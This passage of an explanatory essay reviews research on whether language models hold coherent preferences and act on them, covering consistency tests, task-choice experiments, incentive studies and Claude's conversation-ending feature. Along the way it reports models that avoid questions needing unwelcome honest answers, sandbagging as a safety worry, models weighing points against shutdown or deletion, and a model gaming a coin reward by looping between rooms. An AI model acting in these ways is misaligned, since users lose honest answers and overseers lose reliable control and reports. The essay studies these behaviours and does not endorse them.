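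In one respect the models resemble people. GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various sums after 1 to 60 months, and its answers followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's tend to. On such a curve, an amount loses value quickly at first and then more slowly. For example, suppose that a sum due in *D* months is worth the sum divided by (1 + 0.2 × *D*):

- $100 now is worth 100, and $110 in one month is worth 110 / 1.2 = 92
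- $100 in twelve months is worth 100 / 3.4 = 29.4, and $110 in thirteen months is worth 110 / 3.6 = 30.6

Someone with these preferences plans to wait for the larger sum next year, but changes her mind when the day comes. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that the curve gives weight to the distant future, but it also implies this textbook form of human inconsistency. They didn't test whether GPT-4o reverses its choices in this way, because one option was always available immediately.

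### Changing the format

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell studied tests of whether a model's values match those of a particular culture. They found the results unstable, because small changes in how the same questions were presented could change a model's answers. If a model's preference for individual freedom over family duty depends on how the answer options are laid out, it is hard to call that preference the model's view.

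Mazeika and colleagues had tested whether their results depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the questions inside long logs of software work. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities were highly correlated across these versions.

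These findings can both be right. A correlation over hundreds of outcomes depends mostly on big differences, such as the one between a coffee mug and an asteroid, so it can stay high even when answers flip on many close pairs. Questions about cultural values tend to be close, because reasonable people disagree about them.

The order of the options also matters most when a choice is close. GPT-4o answered "A" when the options were $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues think that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it isn't allowed to say so. They point out that the utilities fit much better when the answers are averaged over both orders, which turns a constant "A" into a 50–50 preference. Perhaps instead a slight bias towards the first option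 decides any case where the model has little preference. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, but on either one GPT-4o values a car at between $1,000 and $10,000.

The form of a question also affects people's answers, even when they are not indifferent. The students who chose one bet and priced the other higher had reported fairly strong preferences.

### Improving one of the options

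Suppose the woman prefers flat A to flat B, and the landlord then lowers the rent on A. She should still prefer A. If she now prefers B, her preference for A was odd, even if she had ranked the flats neatly before.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, June 2026) gave language models a test of this kind. The researchers took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. Under the instructions, a ladder about a generator, for example, should range from poor quality to excellent instead of from one generator to five. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each step was a real improvement in 146 ladders, and 100 passed.

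The researchers compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. For each model, this took 420,000 questions and produced 3,000 curves, each showing how often one ladder beat one fixed statement as the ladder's steps improved. A curve passes if it never falls. For example, a curve of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 48%.

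On average, only 59.5% of curves passed. The table gives Ajayi and colleagues' results for the six models they tested both with and without written reasoning. The last column gives the share of curves with a statistically clear trend across the seven steps.

| Model | Never falls, without reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Clear trend, without → with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
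| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

The failures occur even though models can tell which version is better. When GPT-5.4 directly compared two steps of the same ladder without reasoning, it picked the better one 99.0% of the time. Yet the better version often did worse than the poorer one against the same third statement.

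This is how a model can have no cycles on a fixed list and still fail. Say that the list contains an ordinary generator and a holiday, and the model prefers the generator. It may rank everything else on the list just as neatly. Now add an excellent generator. The model prefers it to the ordinary one, but when it compares the excellent generator with the holiday, it takes the holiday. The three preferences form a cycle, which nobody could have found earlier because the excellent generator wasn't on the list. (A dip from 50% to 48% is a milder failure and doesn't reverse any preference. But Ajayi and colleagues found that models mostly committed firmly to one answer, so many of the dips were probably larger.)

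They also found no sign that coherence rises with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed on 60.0% of curves. This is limited evidence against Mazeika and colleagues, because the comparison includes only one model family with several sizes. Developers also often train small models to imitate larger ones, so a small model's consistency may come from the larger model it imitates.

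Reasoning made the three GPT-5.4 models much more coherent, and Opus and Nemotron slightly more so, but it made GLM less coherent. We should therefore not conclude that reasoning generally makes models coherent.

Another problem with the measure is that a flat curve passes. A model that would always rather save a child than own a generator will never pick the generator, however good it is, so its curve is zero at all seven steps. That is reasonable, but it means a model can score well by having strong preferences that no step on the ladder changes. Opus has the highest score in the table and the fewest clear trends, and its average curve is notably flat. In all six models, reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a clear trend. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from firmer answers, which give a curve fewer chances to dip, rather than from a better ordering of close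 options.

Results also differed by subject. Without reasoning, models passed on 68% of curves about life and species and 38% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the final set had only four ladders on life and species and three on personal freedom.

Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent chooser to score nearly 100%, but they didn't test any people, so we don't know how people would score. A person who had to answer 4,200 questions about one ladder would probably get bored and contradict herself. A score of 59.5% is too low to support the claim that models have a single, well-ordered set of values, but it doesn't show that they are less consistent than people.

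### Six tests with portfolios

A failure on a ladder doesn't show which rule of consistent choice the model broke. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested the rules separately by giving twelve models a simple financial choice. In one example, portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (how much the return varies) of 10%, while portfolio B has 12% and 20%. The model answers with a single letter and no reasoning.

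Neither answer is wrong. One textbook formula scores a portfolio as its expected return minus half of *r* times the squared standard deviation, where *r* is the investor's aversion to risk:

- portfolio A: 0.05 − 0.005*r*
- portfolio B: 0.12 − 0.020*r*

The scores are equal when *r* is about 4.7, so a more cautious investor should take A and a less cautious one should take B. With enough choices of this kind, a researcher can estimate *r* for a model, as for a person. With open models, Buchanan and Foster could also read the scores the model gave the letters A and B, and treat the difference as a measure of how strongly it preferred one portfolio.

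They tested six axioms:

1. **Completeness:** the model picks one of the options on offer instead of writing something else.
2. **Reflexivity:** the same portfolio has the same value under a different label or in a different position.
3. **Monotonicity:** a portfolio with a higher return and no more risk is better.
4. **Transitivity:** there are no cycles.
5. **Continuity:** small changes in return or risk produce small changes in preference.
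6. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** adding a third portfolio doesn't alter the odds between the first two.

The models did perfectly or almost perfectly on monotonicity, transitivity and continuity, and worst on reflexivity and independence. Independence requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same when a third is added. Suppose a model picks portfolio A 73% of the time and portfolio B 27%, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. If a third portfolio that is plainly worse than A takes 10% of the choices, A should get about 66% and B 24%. In practice, adding a bad option could shift the odds. Shoppers have a similar weakness, known as the decoy effect, which is why a shop might stock an overpriced version of the product it wants to sell.

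According to Buchanan and Foster, the order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable, but their strength varies. This variation changes the model's choices only when it is nearly indifferent between the options, as with GPT-4o and the car. They also found that every model they tested was averse to risk, but how averse depended on the company that made it, so models from different companies could produce quite different portfolios from the same instruction to invest.

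The portfolio results are much more favourable than those from the ladders, probably because the task is much narrower. Two numbers describe a portfolio completely, and any model can tell that 12% is more than 5%. A model comparing a generator with a holiday has no such numbers to use.

### Preferences inferred from diagnoses

A doctor's decision to rule out a disease doesn't by itself show whether she thinks the disease is unlikely or doesn't much mind missing it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by asking models both for the probability of an illness and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two settings.

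Suppose that a false alarm costs 1 point, a missed illness 5 and deferring 0.5, and that the model puts the chance of illness at 20%:

- diagnose the illness: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- rule it out: 0.2 × 5 = 1.0
- defer: 0.5

It should defer, because with these costs it should rule the illness out when the probability is below 10%, diagnose it above 50%, and defer in between. The researchers infer the costs from the model's decisions. If a model switches from ruling out to deferring at 10%, and from deferring to diagnosing at 50%, it must treat a missed illness as five times as bad as a false alarm. Real decisions are noisier, so they estimate the costs with a statistical fit. They then count how many decisions match the fitted costs and the model's own probabilities.

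Yamin and colleagues found that the models' preferences were substantially but not perfectly consistent. They call these preferences "revealed", but the choices affected no patients, so in the stricter sense these are stated preferences about realistic cases.

When asked how bad different errors were, all the models struggled to give the answers that best explained their own decisions. A model might report that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm and then decide as if it were twice as bad. This recalls the people who confidently explained why they had picked a photograph they had in fact rejected. The models also struggled to adopt a user's view of how bad each error was, which is more worrying in practice. A hospital that tells a model how serious it considers missed illnesses can't assume the model's decisions will reflect this.

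### Letting the model decline to choose

Forced-choice tests are based on the assumption that the subject has a preference. Many people asked whether honesty matters more than kindness would answer that it depends. If a researcher insisted on a one-word answer, they would give one, but she might learn little from it about how they would act in a specific situation, such as a funeral.

In *Mind the Gap* (January 2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues examined how much this assumption affects the results, using 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They asked each model which of two values it puts first, and separately what it would do in 3,000 dilemmas in which values conflict. In some versions the model had to pick a side, while in others it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

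When models could decline to choose between values in the abstract, they did so in at least 48.2% of comparisons, and some never chose at all. Mahajan and colleagues dropped these neutral answers and ranked the values by the rest. The models still had to choose in the dilemmas, and the rankings from the two kinds of question agreed much better than before. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The dropped answers seem to have been mostly noise, and the remaining ones predicted the model's decisions fairly well.

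When models could decline in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many answered "depends" so often that few decisions were left to rank, so the low correlations don't show that these models do the opposite of what they say. Answering "depends" may express real uncertainty or a cautious habit from training, and the experiment doesn't show which. In most real situations, a model that gives this answer also leaves the dilemma unresolved.

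The relation between consistency and capability also depended on the method. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable ones made decisions that agreed better with their stated values when they could decline only the abstract questions (a correlation of 0.58). When models had to answer every question, there was no clear relation (−0.2).

Daniel Paleka's 2024 essay *The Two Types of LLM Preferences* distinguishes weak preferences from strong ones. Roughly, a weak preference appears only when somebody insists on an answer, while a strong one also appears when the model is free to do something else. A model's preference for a kayak over a horse is presumably weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5's aversion to planning a mass poisoning looks strong, because it affected how the model completed a message about a coin toss when nobody had asked for a preference.

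This distinction seems to reduce much of the disagreement about consistency. Changes of label, order or format should affect weak preferences most, and a list of 500 miscellaneous outcomes must contain thousands of pairs between which a model has at most a weak preference. People also have few settled views about kayaks and horses. But the distinction can't explain all the inconsistency, because models in the ladders contradicted themselves from one step to the next even when they committed firmly to each answer.

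### Training a model to be coherent

Developers can also make a model's preferences more orderly by training it. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another model played people with profiles from the American census. The trained model's answers matched the assembly's majority on 90.6% of new questions, up from 73.2%. Buchanan and Foster similarly trained an open model to have a specified level of risk aversion, and its choices matched the target closely. Prompting is less reliable. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own ranking of values into its instructions, its decisions often matched that ranking less than before.

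Andrews concludes from this possibility that coherence can be trained in and does not show which objective produces it. Consider three models that give the same well-ordered answers about poverty, money and asteroids. One might have a stake in the outcomes, in whatever sense a model can. Another might aim to say what a kind and sensible assistant would say, and the third might aim to give whatever answers its developer had rewarded. All three would have the same utilities and the same scores on every consistency test, but they might act very differently when kindness and reward required different actions.

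This limits what researchers could conclude from better scores in future. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their ladders as a reward signal to make models more coherent. That could well make assistants more predictable, which would be useful. But a model trained until its curves never fell would have learned to keep its answers in order, and it might not care any more about generators than before.

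## Whether models' preferences guide what they do

A model can rank kayaks, holidays and asteroids consistently without the ranking affecting what it does. If the woman with the three flats kept telling her friends that she preferred flat A but then signed for C when she could have taken A, they would begin to doubt that she had ever preferred A. Most tests of consistency record only a model's answers, which have no consequences, so they don't show whether the model would act on the preferences it states.

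Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' general opinions on sacrificing one life to save five with their decisions when a prompt put them in control of a runaway trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the trolley is still imaginary, so even this more vivid question only elicits stated preferences. To avoid this problem, they made each model do whatever it picked.

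### Making models do the task they pick

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt offered two tasks, and the model had to write "A" or "B" on the first line and then get on with the one it had named. A model that picked 160 temperature conversions over 80 had 160 conversions to write out. (On long office tasks the researchers cut the answer off after 300 tokens to save money, but the model couldn't know that when it chose.)

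In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same kind of task, one twice as long as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms such as NASA). Each model made 900 choices. With the length of the output held equal, models usually favoured the short version more when the task was tedious. A model that simply disliked long answers would have favoured it equally for both sorts of task.

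This gap tended to be wider in more capable models. Its correlation with a general ability score was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the lower figure could be chance with so few models. The more capable reasoning models also chose the longer version of creative tasks more often, so they weren't just saving effort.

Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but the two groups of tasks also differ in whether an answer can be incorrect, as a temperature conversion can and a metaphor can't. A list of 160 conversions gives a model twice as many chances to make a mistake as a list of 80. A model whose training penalised wrong answers might have learned to prefer fewer such chances, and in this experiment that preference would look like an aversion to boredom. Testing a dull task with no wrong answers, such as listing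 any 80 nouns, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Another experiment used 180 real Quora questions of nine types and 20 artificial ones, which Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions. To make the leisure questions, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had another model invent a casual question that each piece could have answered. An essay on the hidden complexity of fungi, for example, became a question about what is so special about them. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, often by hundreds of Elo points. Requests to explain a concept or fix a problem came next. All 20 models disliked recommending products and making ethical judgements. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite types was typically over 600 points, enough for the favourite to win 97% of comparisons between the two.

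The term "leisure" is loose, since the models were still answering questions, such as one about fungi. They picked questions whose answers resembled what they would have written unprompted. They may favour those subjects, or may just pick whichever answer they can produce most readily. The leisure questions were also the only type written by a model. The researchers told it to imitate the bluntness and odd capitals of real users, but its writing may still have differed from theirs in other ways. The 20 models generally preferred well-written questions, so this may have affected their choices.

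The office tasks came from GDPval, a collection published by OpenAI. Tasks from professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest, while those from real estate, retail and finance ranked low. The models agreed less about office work than about questions: the median correlation between pairs of models was 0.53 across industries, compared with 0.79 across types of question.

The researchers also gave each model some free time. The models wrote 400 essays on any subject they liked. Another model labelled 336 of them "contemplative", and the most common theme was memory. The models differed more when they had a terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and other mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

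### Questions with unwelcome answers

To find out what made a question attractive, Wang and colleagues had the models label 514 questions on 15 features and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. One feature was how likely the person asking was to find an honest answer unwelcome. Someone who asks whether her novel is ready for publishers might be in this position. A high rating cost a question 310 Elo points, so a model would pick it over an otherwise equal question with a low rating only about one time in seven:

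1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)) = 1 / 6.96, or about 14%

A high risk of harm had a smaller effect (120 points), and obscenity had a larger one (463 points). A question that gave the model a lot of room to help gained 204 points.

All 20 models avoided questions that called for telling the user an unwelcome truth, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. Favoring someone else's question is harder to detect than the open flattery of earlier chatbots. The models did favor questions from people in distress, so they don't avoid everyone who might be upset.

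The labels are a weak point because each model's result depends on its own view of which questions have unwelcome answers, and the models agreed only moderately about this (0.57, where 1 is full agreement). Still, it seems right that a model's own reading of a question should guide its choice. It is less clear how the avoidance would appear in ordinary use, because chatbots rarely get to choose which of two people to answer. A model talking only to the novelist might tell her the truth or give her vague advice about revision, and the experiment didn't test this because it measured which questions models chose and not how honestly they answered.

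### Picking whatever comes first

The order of the options strongly affected some models' choices. On office tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 Elo points, or odds of 257 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639 points, or about 40 to 1. Wang and colleagues put the tasks in random order and estimated the bias separately, so it shouldn't distort their ratings much. But a task's position often predicted these two models' choices better than its content did. Models that reason before answering had an average bias of about 100 points on office tasks, compared with 417 for models that never reason.

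More capable models also had fewer preference cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with stated preferences. For the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong position bias, it weakened only slightly, to −0.60, although the rank correlation became weak enough to be due to chance. For the office tasks, leaving those models out gave a correlation of −0.25, which is hard to distinguish from zero. So on office tasks, more capable models may look more coherent mainly because they don't just pick the first option listed. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because they consider circular preferences incoherent whatever the cause. Those figures fairly describe what the models do, but they don't show that a more capable model has better-ordered likes and dislikes.

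### Whether training explains the preferences

Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences are emergent, meaning the goals of training don't easily explain them. Developers want assistants that readily sort 160 words, since customers will pay for that, and have no obvious reason to make a model dislike real estate.

But the researchers had no access to the base models, so they couldn't check which preferences existed before the models became assistants. Books and web forums are full of people complaining about dull work, and a model trained on them could have picked up the complaint. Wang and colleagues object that avoiding tedium conflicts with the helpful assistant character these models play. Yet a helpful human assistant might also avoid tedium when given the choice, picking a short list to sort over a long one, even though she would sort the long one if her boss asked.

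### Promising a model something it prefers

People also show what they want by working for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do the same. They had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, choose between outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas, saving 1,000 people from a particular country, or adopting a policy. Each model's choices fitted a ranking well, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices not used in the fitting.

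The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each pair of texts, one prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other named one from the bottom third. A panel of three models, which could not see the promises, judged which text was better. The table gives the results, excluding ties, of this comparison and three others that Zhou and Ackerman ran in much the same way.

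| Prompt for one text | Prompt for the other text | How often the first text won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| promises a preferred outcome | promises a less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| urges the model to do its best | doesn't | 76.8% |
| calls the model "world-class" | calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| promises a harmful outcome | promises nothing | 40.5% |

The figure of 51.2% is indistinguishable from an even split, and no model wrote reliably better for a preferred outcome on any of the four tasks. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before they wrote their essays changed this. The models wrote no better for the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than for a competition with nothing at stake.

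The other rows rule out some simple explanations. A plea for effort improved the models' work, so they weren't already writing as well as they could. The judges could tell better texts from worse ones. The models also wrote worse when the sponsor's money would go to a harmful cause, so they hadn't simply ignored how it would be used.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these utilities are not desires that motivate a model the way similar preferences motivate an animal. The evidence is good for the outcomes they tested, although they left out the newest and most expensive models. The last row complicates the conclusion, because a model that writes a worse abstract when a harmful project would benefit seems to be acting on a preference. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, rather than taking them from each model's own ranking, but a dislike that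 comes from training can still guide behaviour. Alternatively, a harmful topic may have made the models' writing stiff and cautious without the models aiming at anything. The researchers removed outright refusals, but they may not have caught every half-hearted one.

### Picking work and working harder

The two experiments are compatible. A translator may choose a novel over a tax form whenever she can and still translate the tax form with care. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a preference only had to determine which task a model did next. For Zhou and Ackerman to see an effect, a model also had to put in more effort now because of a later outcome it preferred. A model might choose tasks by preference without making that extra effort.

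Still, the comparison with the translator is too generous to the models. She may do her best on every job, whereas they could have done better. Someone who believed that 1,000 lives depended on her essay would use any effort she had to spare. Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor, which would be reasonable. But they had no better reason to believe in a sponsor with a harmful project, and that sponsor did affect their writing.

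Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) approached the question from AI safety in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* One of their concerns is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model can't do this strategically for its own ends unless its preferences affect its behaviour. In most earlier studies, researchers told models to act in particular ways, so they couldn't separate the models' preferences from their obedience. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the pattern of their refusals, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks.

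Preferences seem to affect what a model picks, recommends or declines more than how well it does its tasks. This could still matter a great deal to a charity, because a model that preferred its rival might write equally good grant proposals for both but recommend only the rival to donors.

A model's answers can be a poor guide even to its choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, compares preferences fitted to models' answers with what the models did in the final round of several games, where there is no later move to plan for and so strategy shouldn't hide a preference. It reports that predictions based on the fitted preferences were most consistently wrong about the model's own winnings. How far they missed on the partner's winnings and the effect on the environment depended on the game and the model.

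### Giving up a point to avoid deletion

A preference can also show in what somebody will give up for it. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked eight models to play a game in which they pick 1, 2 or 3 and score that many points. They told the models to maximise their points, but in five versions of the game picking 3 also carried a penalty, such as being shut down for a while, losing computing power or running a risk of deletion. The penalty ranged from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable). In a sixth version, picking 2 earned free time instead. They asked each question 50 times at every level.

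A model that weighs points against deletion should pick 3 when the risk of deletion is low and stop once the risk is high enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 3 until the risk reached about 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped as soon as there was any risk, which seems sensible when the reward is one extra point.

Eight models and six versions made 48 combinations. Mikaelson and colleagues found a clear trade-off in five of them (10.4%). Behaviour changed gradually in one of the five and switched at a threshold in the other four. (Their introduction gives 8.3%, which counts only the threshold cases.) They classed 17 combinations as weak and found no trade-off in 26 (54.2%). They conclude that current systems lack a unified set of preferences.

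A trade-off counted as clear only if the model's choices moved steadily in one direction, which is a very strict standard. How often GPT-4o picked the main option varied by 90 percentage points with the severity of restrictions on its abilities, but this counted as weak because the change wasn't steady. With 50 answers per level, a single chance dip is enough to break a steady trend. The absence of a trade-off is also ambiguous. The prompt set scoring points as the model's goal, so a Claude model that kept picking 3 was following instructions. Accepting a mild inconvenience for a higher score in a game wouldn't show that a person lacked preferences.

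Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid shutdown only so that they can keep scoring. They removed that reason by telling the models that it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost exactly as before. GPT-5's response to losing abilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that it had been acting strategically. But they used only 10 answers per level this time, and the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, so the smaller sample could explain the loss of significance.

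All the stakes were imaginary, as the researchers acknowledge. They could not switch off GPT-5 for an hour or give Claude a free afternoon. The models' choices therefore resemble the students' imaginary bets more than the games the students played for money.

### Coins for reading insults

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, built a small world where models could act on their stated preferences. They first asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness, while the older Sonnet 3.7 talked more about AI and creativity. Each model then explored four rooms of 20 letters each. One room held letters on the model's favourite subjects, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model, respectively. Every session began with a tour so that the model knew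 what each room contained.

In some sessions the model could wander freely. In others it had 200 coins and had to pay to enter a room, 20 for its favourite subjects and only 2 for the criticism. In a third set of sessions the rooms paid the model, with 2 coins for its favourite subjects and 20 for the criticism. The table shows the average number of letters read per session in those two rooms. (The figure for Sonnet 3.7's favourite subjects in free sessions is worked out from its share of all letters.)

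| Model | Room | Free | Paying to enter | Earning coins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4 | favourite subjects | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4 | criticism | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | favourite subjects | 9.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Sonnet 4 | criticism | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | favourite subjects | about 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | criticism | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

Without rewards or other incentives, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 acted in line with their earlier answers, while Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference. When rewards were added, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 turned to the letters that criticised them, and Opus 4 read almost as many of those as of its favourites. In some sessions, Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the room with the highest reward without reading anything, collecting an average of 1,150 coins. In one session, Opus 4 wrote about its own hypocrisy, decided to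 resist the coins and spent much of the time in the hallway.

Opus 4 kept visiting its favourite room when entry cost ten times as much, which impressed Tagliabue and Dung. The fee hardly mattered, though, because one payment let a model read any number of letters in a room, and 42 of its 200 coins would have opened all four rooms. The models often failed to understand this. They also got stuck in loops, partly because the program showed them only their last 100 actions.

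The coins had no use either, and nobody told the models what they were for. If a person sat through insults to earn useless coins, we might think she had misunderstood the exercise. The Sonnet models may have misunderstood it too, since they have probably seen thousands of games in which the aim is to collect coins. A better test would let them spend the coins on something, such as more time with their favourite letters. As it stands, the experiment shows that for two of the three models an announced score easily outweighed a stated interest.

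### Attitudes that follow an essay

Behaviour can also change preferences. A classic claim in psychology is that people who write an essay against their own opinion shift towards the view they argued for, and shift further if they think they chose to write it. The usual explanation, cognitive dissonance, is that people dislike the mismatch between what they believe and what they freely did, so they adjust the belief.

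In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then to evaluate him. Its evaluations shifted toward the essay's position, and they shifted further when the prompt gave it the illusion of choosing which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues saw this as a trace of something like a human self.

Text prediction could also explain this result. The essay stays in the text that the model is continuing, and most writers who have just praised Putin go on to rate him favourably. The text also includes the choice, and a writer who praises him when free to do otherwise is more likely to mean it than one who is following orders, so a model that is good at continuing text should rate him higher still. This explanation requires only the kind of guess about a character that, according to the role-play view, models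 already make. It doesn't require the model to feel discomfort or have a self.

The human effect is also less certain than textbooks suggest. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication by 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 participants. People's attitudes moved towards the essays they had written, but giving them a choice made no clear difference. GPT-4o may therefore have behaved more like the people described in psychology textbooks than like actual people, perhaps because its training data included those textbooks.

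### Task preferences and ending conversations in Claude

Most of these experiments took place in artificial settings. For models that the public uses, the fullest reports on preferences come from Anthropic, which publishes a document called a system card with each major Claude model. The May 2025 system card for Claude 4 describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 chose between pairs of tasks and could also opt out. Anthropic reported that the model avoided tasks that could cause real harm and favoured creative, helpful and philosophical ones.

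The option to opt out is useful because a forced choice between two unpleasant tasks shows only which is less unpleasant. Anthropic set the rating of opting out at zero, so a negative rating means the model would rather not do the task at all. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, an outside test, copies this feature to compare different models on one scale. Its tasks range from writing a guide on how to build a cheap water filter to doing nothing. It fits the ratings with a Bradley-Terry model instead of Anthropic's Elo scores.

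Anthropic repeated such tests for later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. Wang and colleagues point out that the system cards cover only Claude models and only five features of a task: how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent it is, and how much agency it gives the model. Anthropic also trains the models it tests to avoid harm, so when a Claude model turns down a harmful task, the refusal may be mainly evidence that the training worked. But Wang and colleagues' own study of 20 models, including several Claude models, offers some outside support. It found that models from every provider tended to avoid risky questions.

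In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in its chat apps. Tagliabue and Dung mention this as a measure for abusive interactions that Anthropic explicitly linked to its research on model welfare. Claude is supposed to end a conversation as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect it have failed, or if the user asks. It is not supposed to do so when someone may be at risk of harming themselves or others. Once Claude ends a conversation, the user can't continue it but can start another immediately.

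Anthropic gave three reasons for the decision, all from its own tests of Opus 4 before release: the model strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks, showed apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations that allowed it. Only the first finding has anything like independent confirmation. The evidence of distress depends on how Anthropic interpreted the model's words, and outsiders cannot see how often Claude ends real conversations or what leads up to it.

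When Claude ends an abusive conversation, it does more than state a preference. But Anthropic wrote the rules for when to leave, so Claude could be following them as it follows its rules about what to refuse. Researchers could test this by keeping the rules the same and varying what the model has reason to dislike. If Claude's instructions treated insults and repetition alike, but it left sooner when users insulted it than when they repeated themselves, something other than the instructions would have to explain the difference.

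## Whether there is one decision-maker inside

Mikaelson and colleagues concluded that current models lack a unified set of preferences, but it isn't obvious how unified a person's are. A woman looking for an apartment may want light, quiet and a good kitchen, and still manage to choose one. Many neuroscientists think she can do this because her brain converts all three into a single quantity, called a common currency, that lets her compare anything with anything else.

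### Apple juice and grape juice

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for a common currency in macaque monkeys. They recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while the monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) illustrates the method. A monkey generally prefers grape juice to apple juice, but it will take the apple if there is enough of it. If it takes the grape only half the time when one unit of grape competes with three of apple, then grape is worth three times as much to it:

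- 6 units of apple juice: 6 × 1 = 6
- 2 units of grape juice: 2 × 3 = 6

Some neurons fired at about the same rate for either of these amounts of juice, although one was three times as large as the other. So their activity reflected how much the monkey valued what it chose, whichever juice that was. Their firing also didn't depend on which side a juice was on, so the neurons weren't just preparing a movement to the left or right.

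The researchers then added a third juice. The monkeys preferred A to B, B to C, and A to C, and the neurons responded to B in the same way whether the alternative was A or C. Padoa-Schioppa suggested that this could explain why choices are transitive. If each juice has the same number whatever else is on offer, the preferences can't form a cycle, for the same reason that the cleaning robot's planner couldn't have one.

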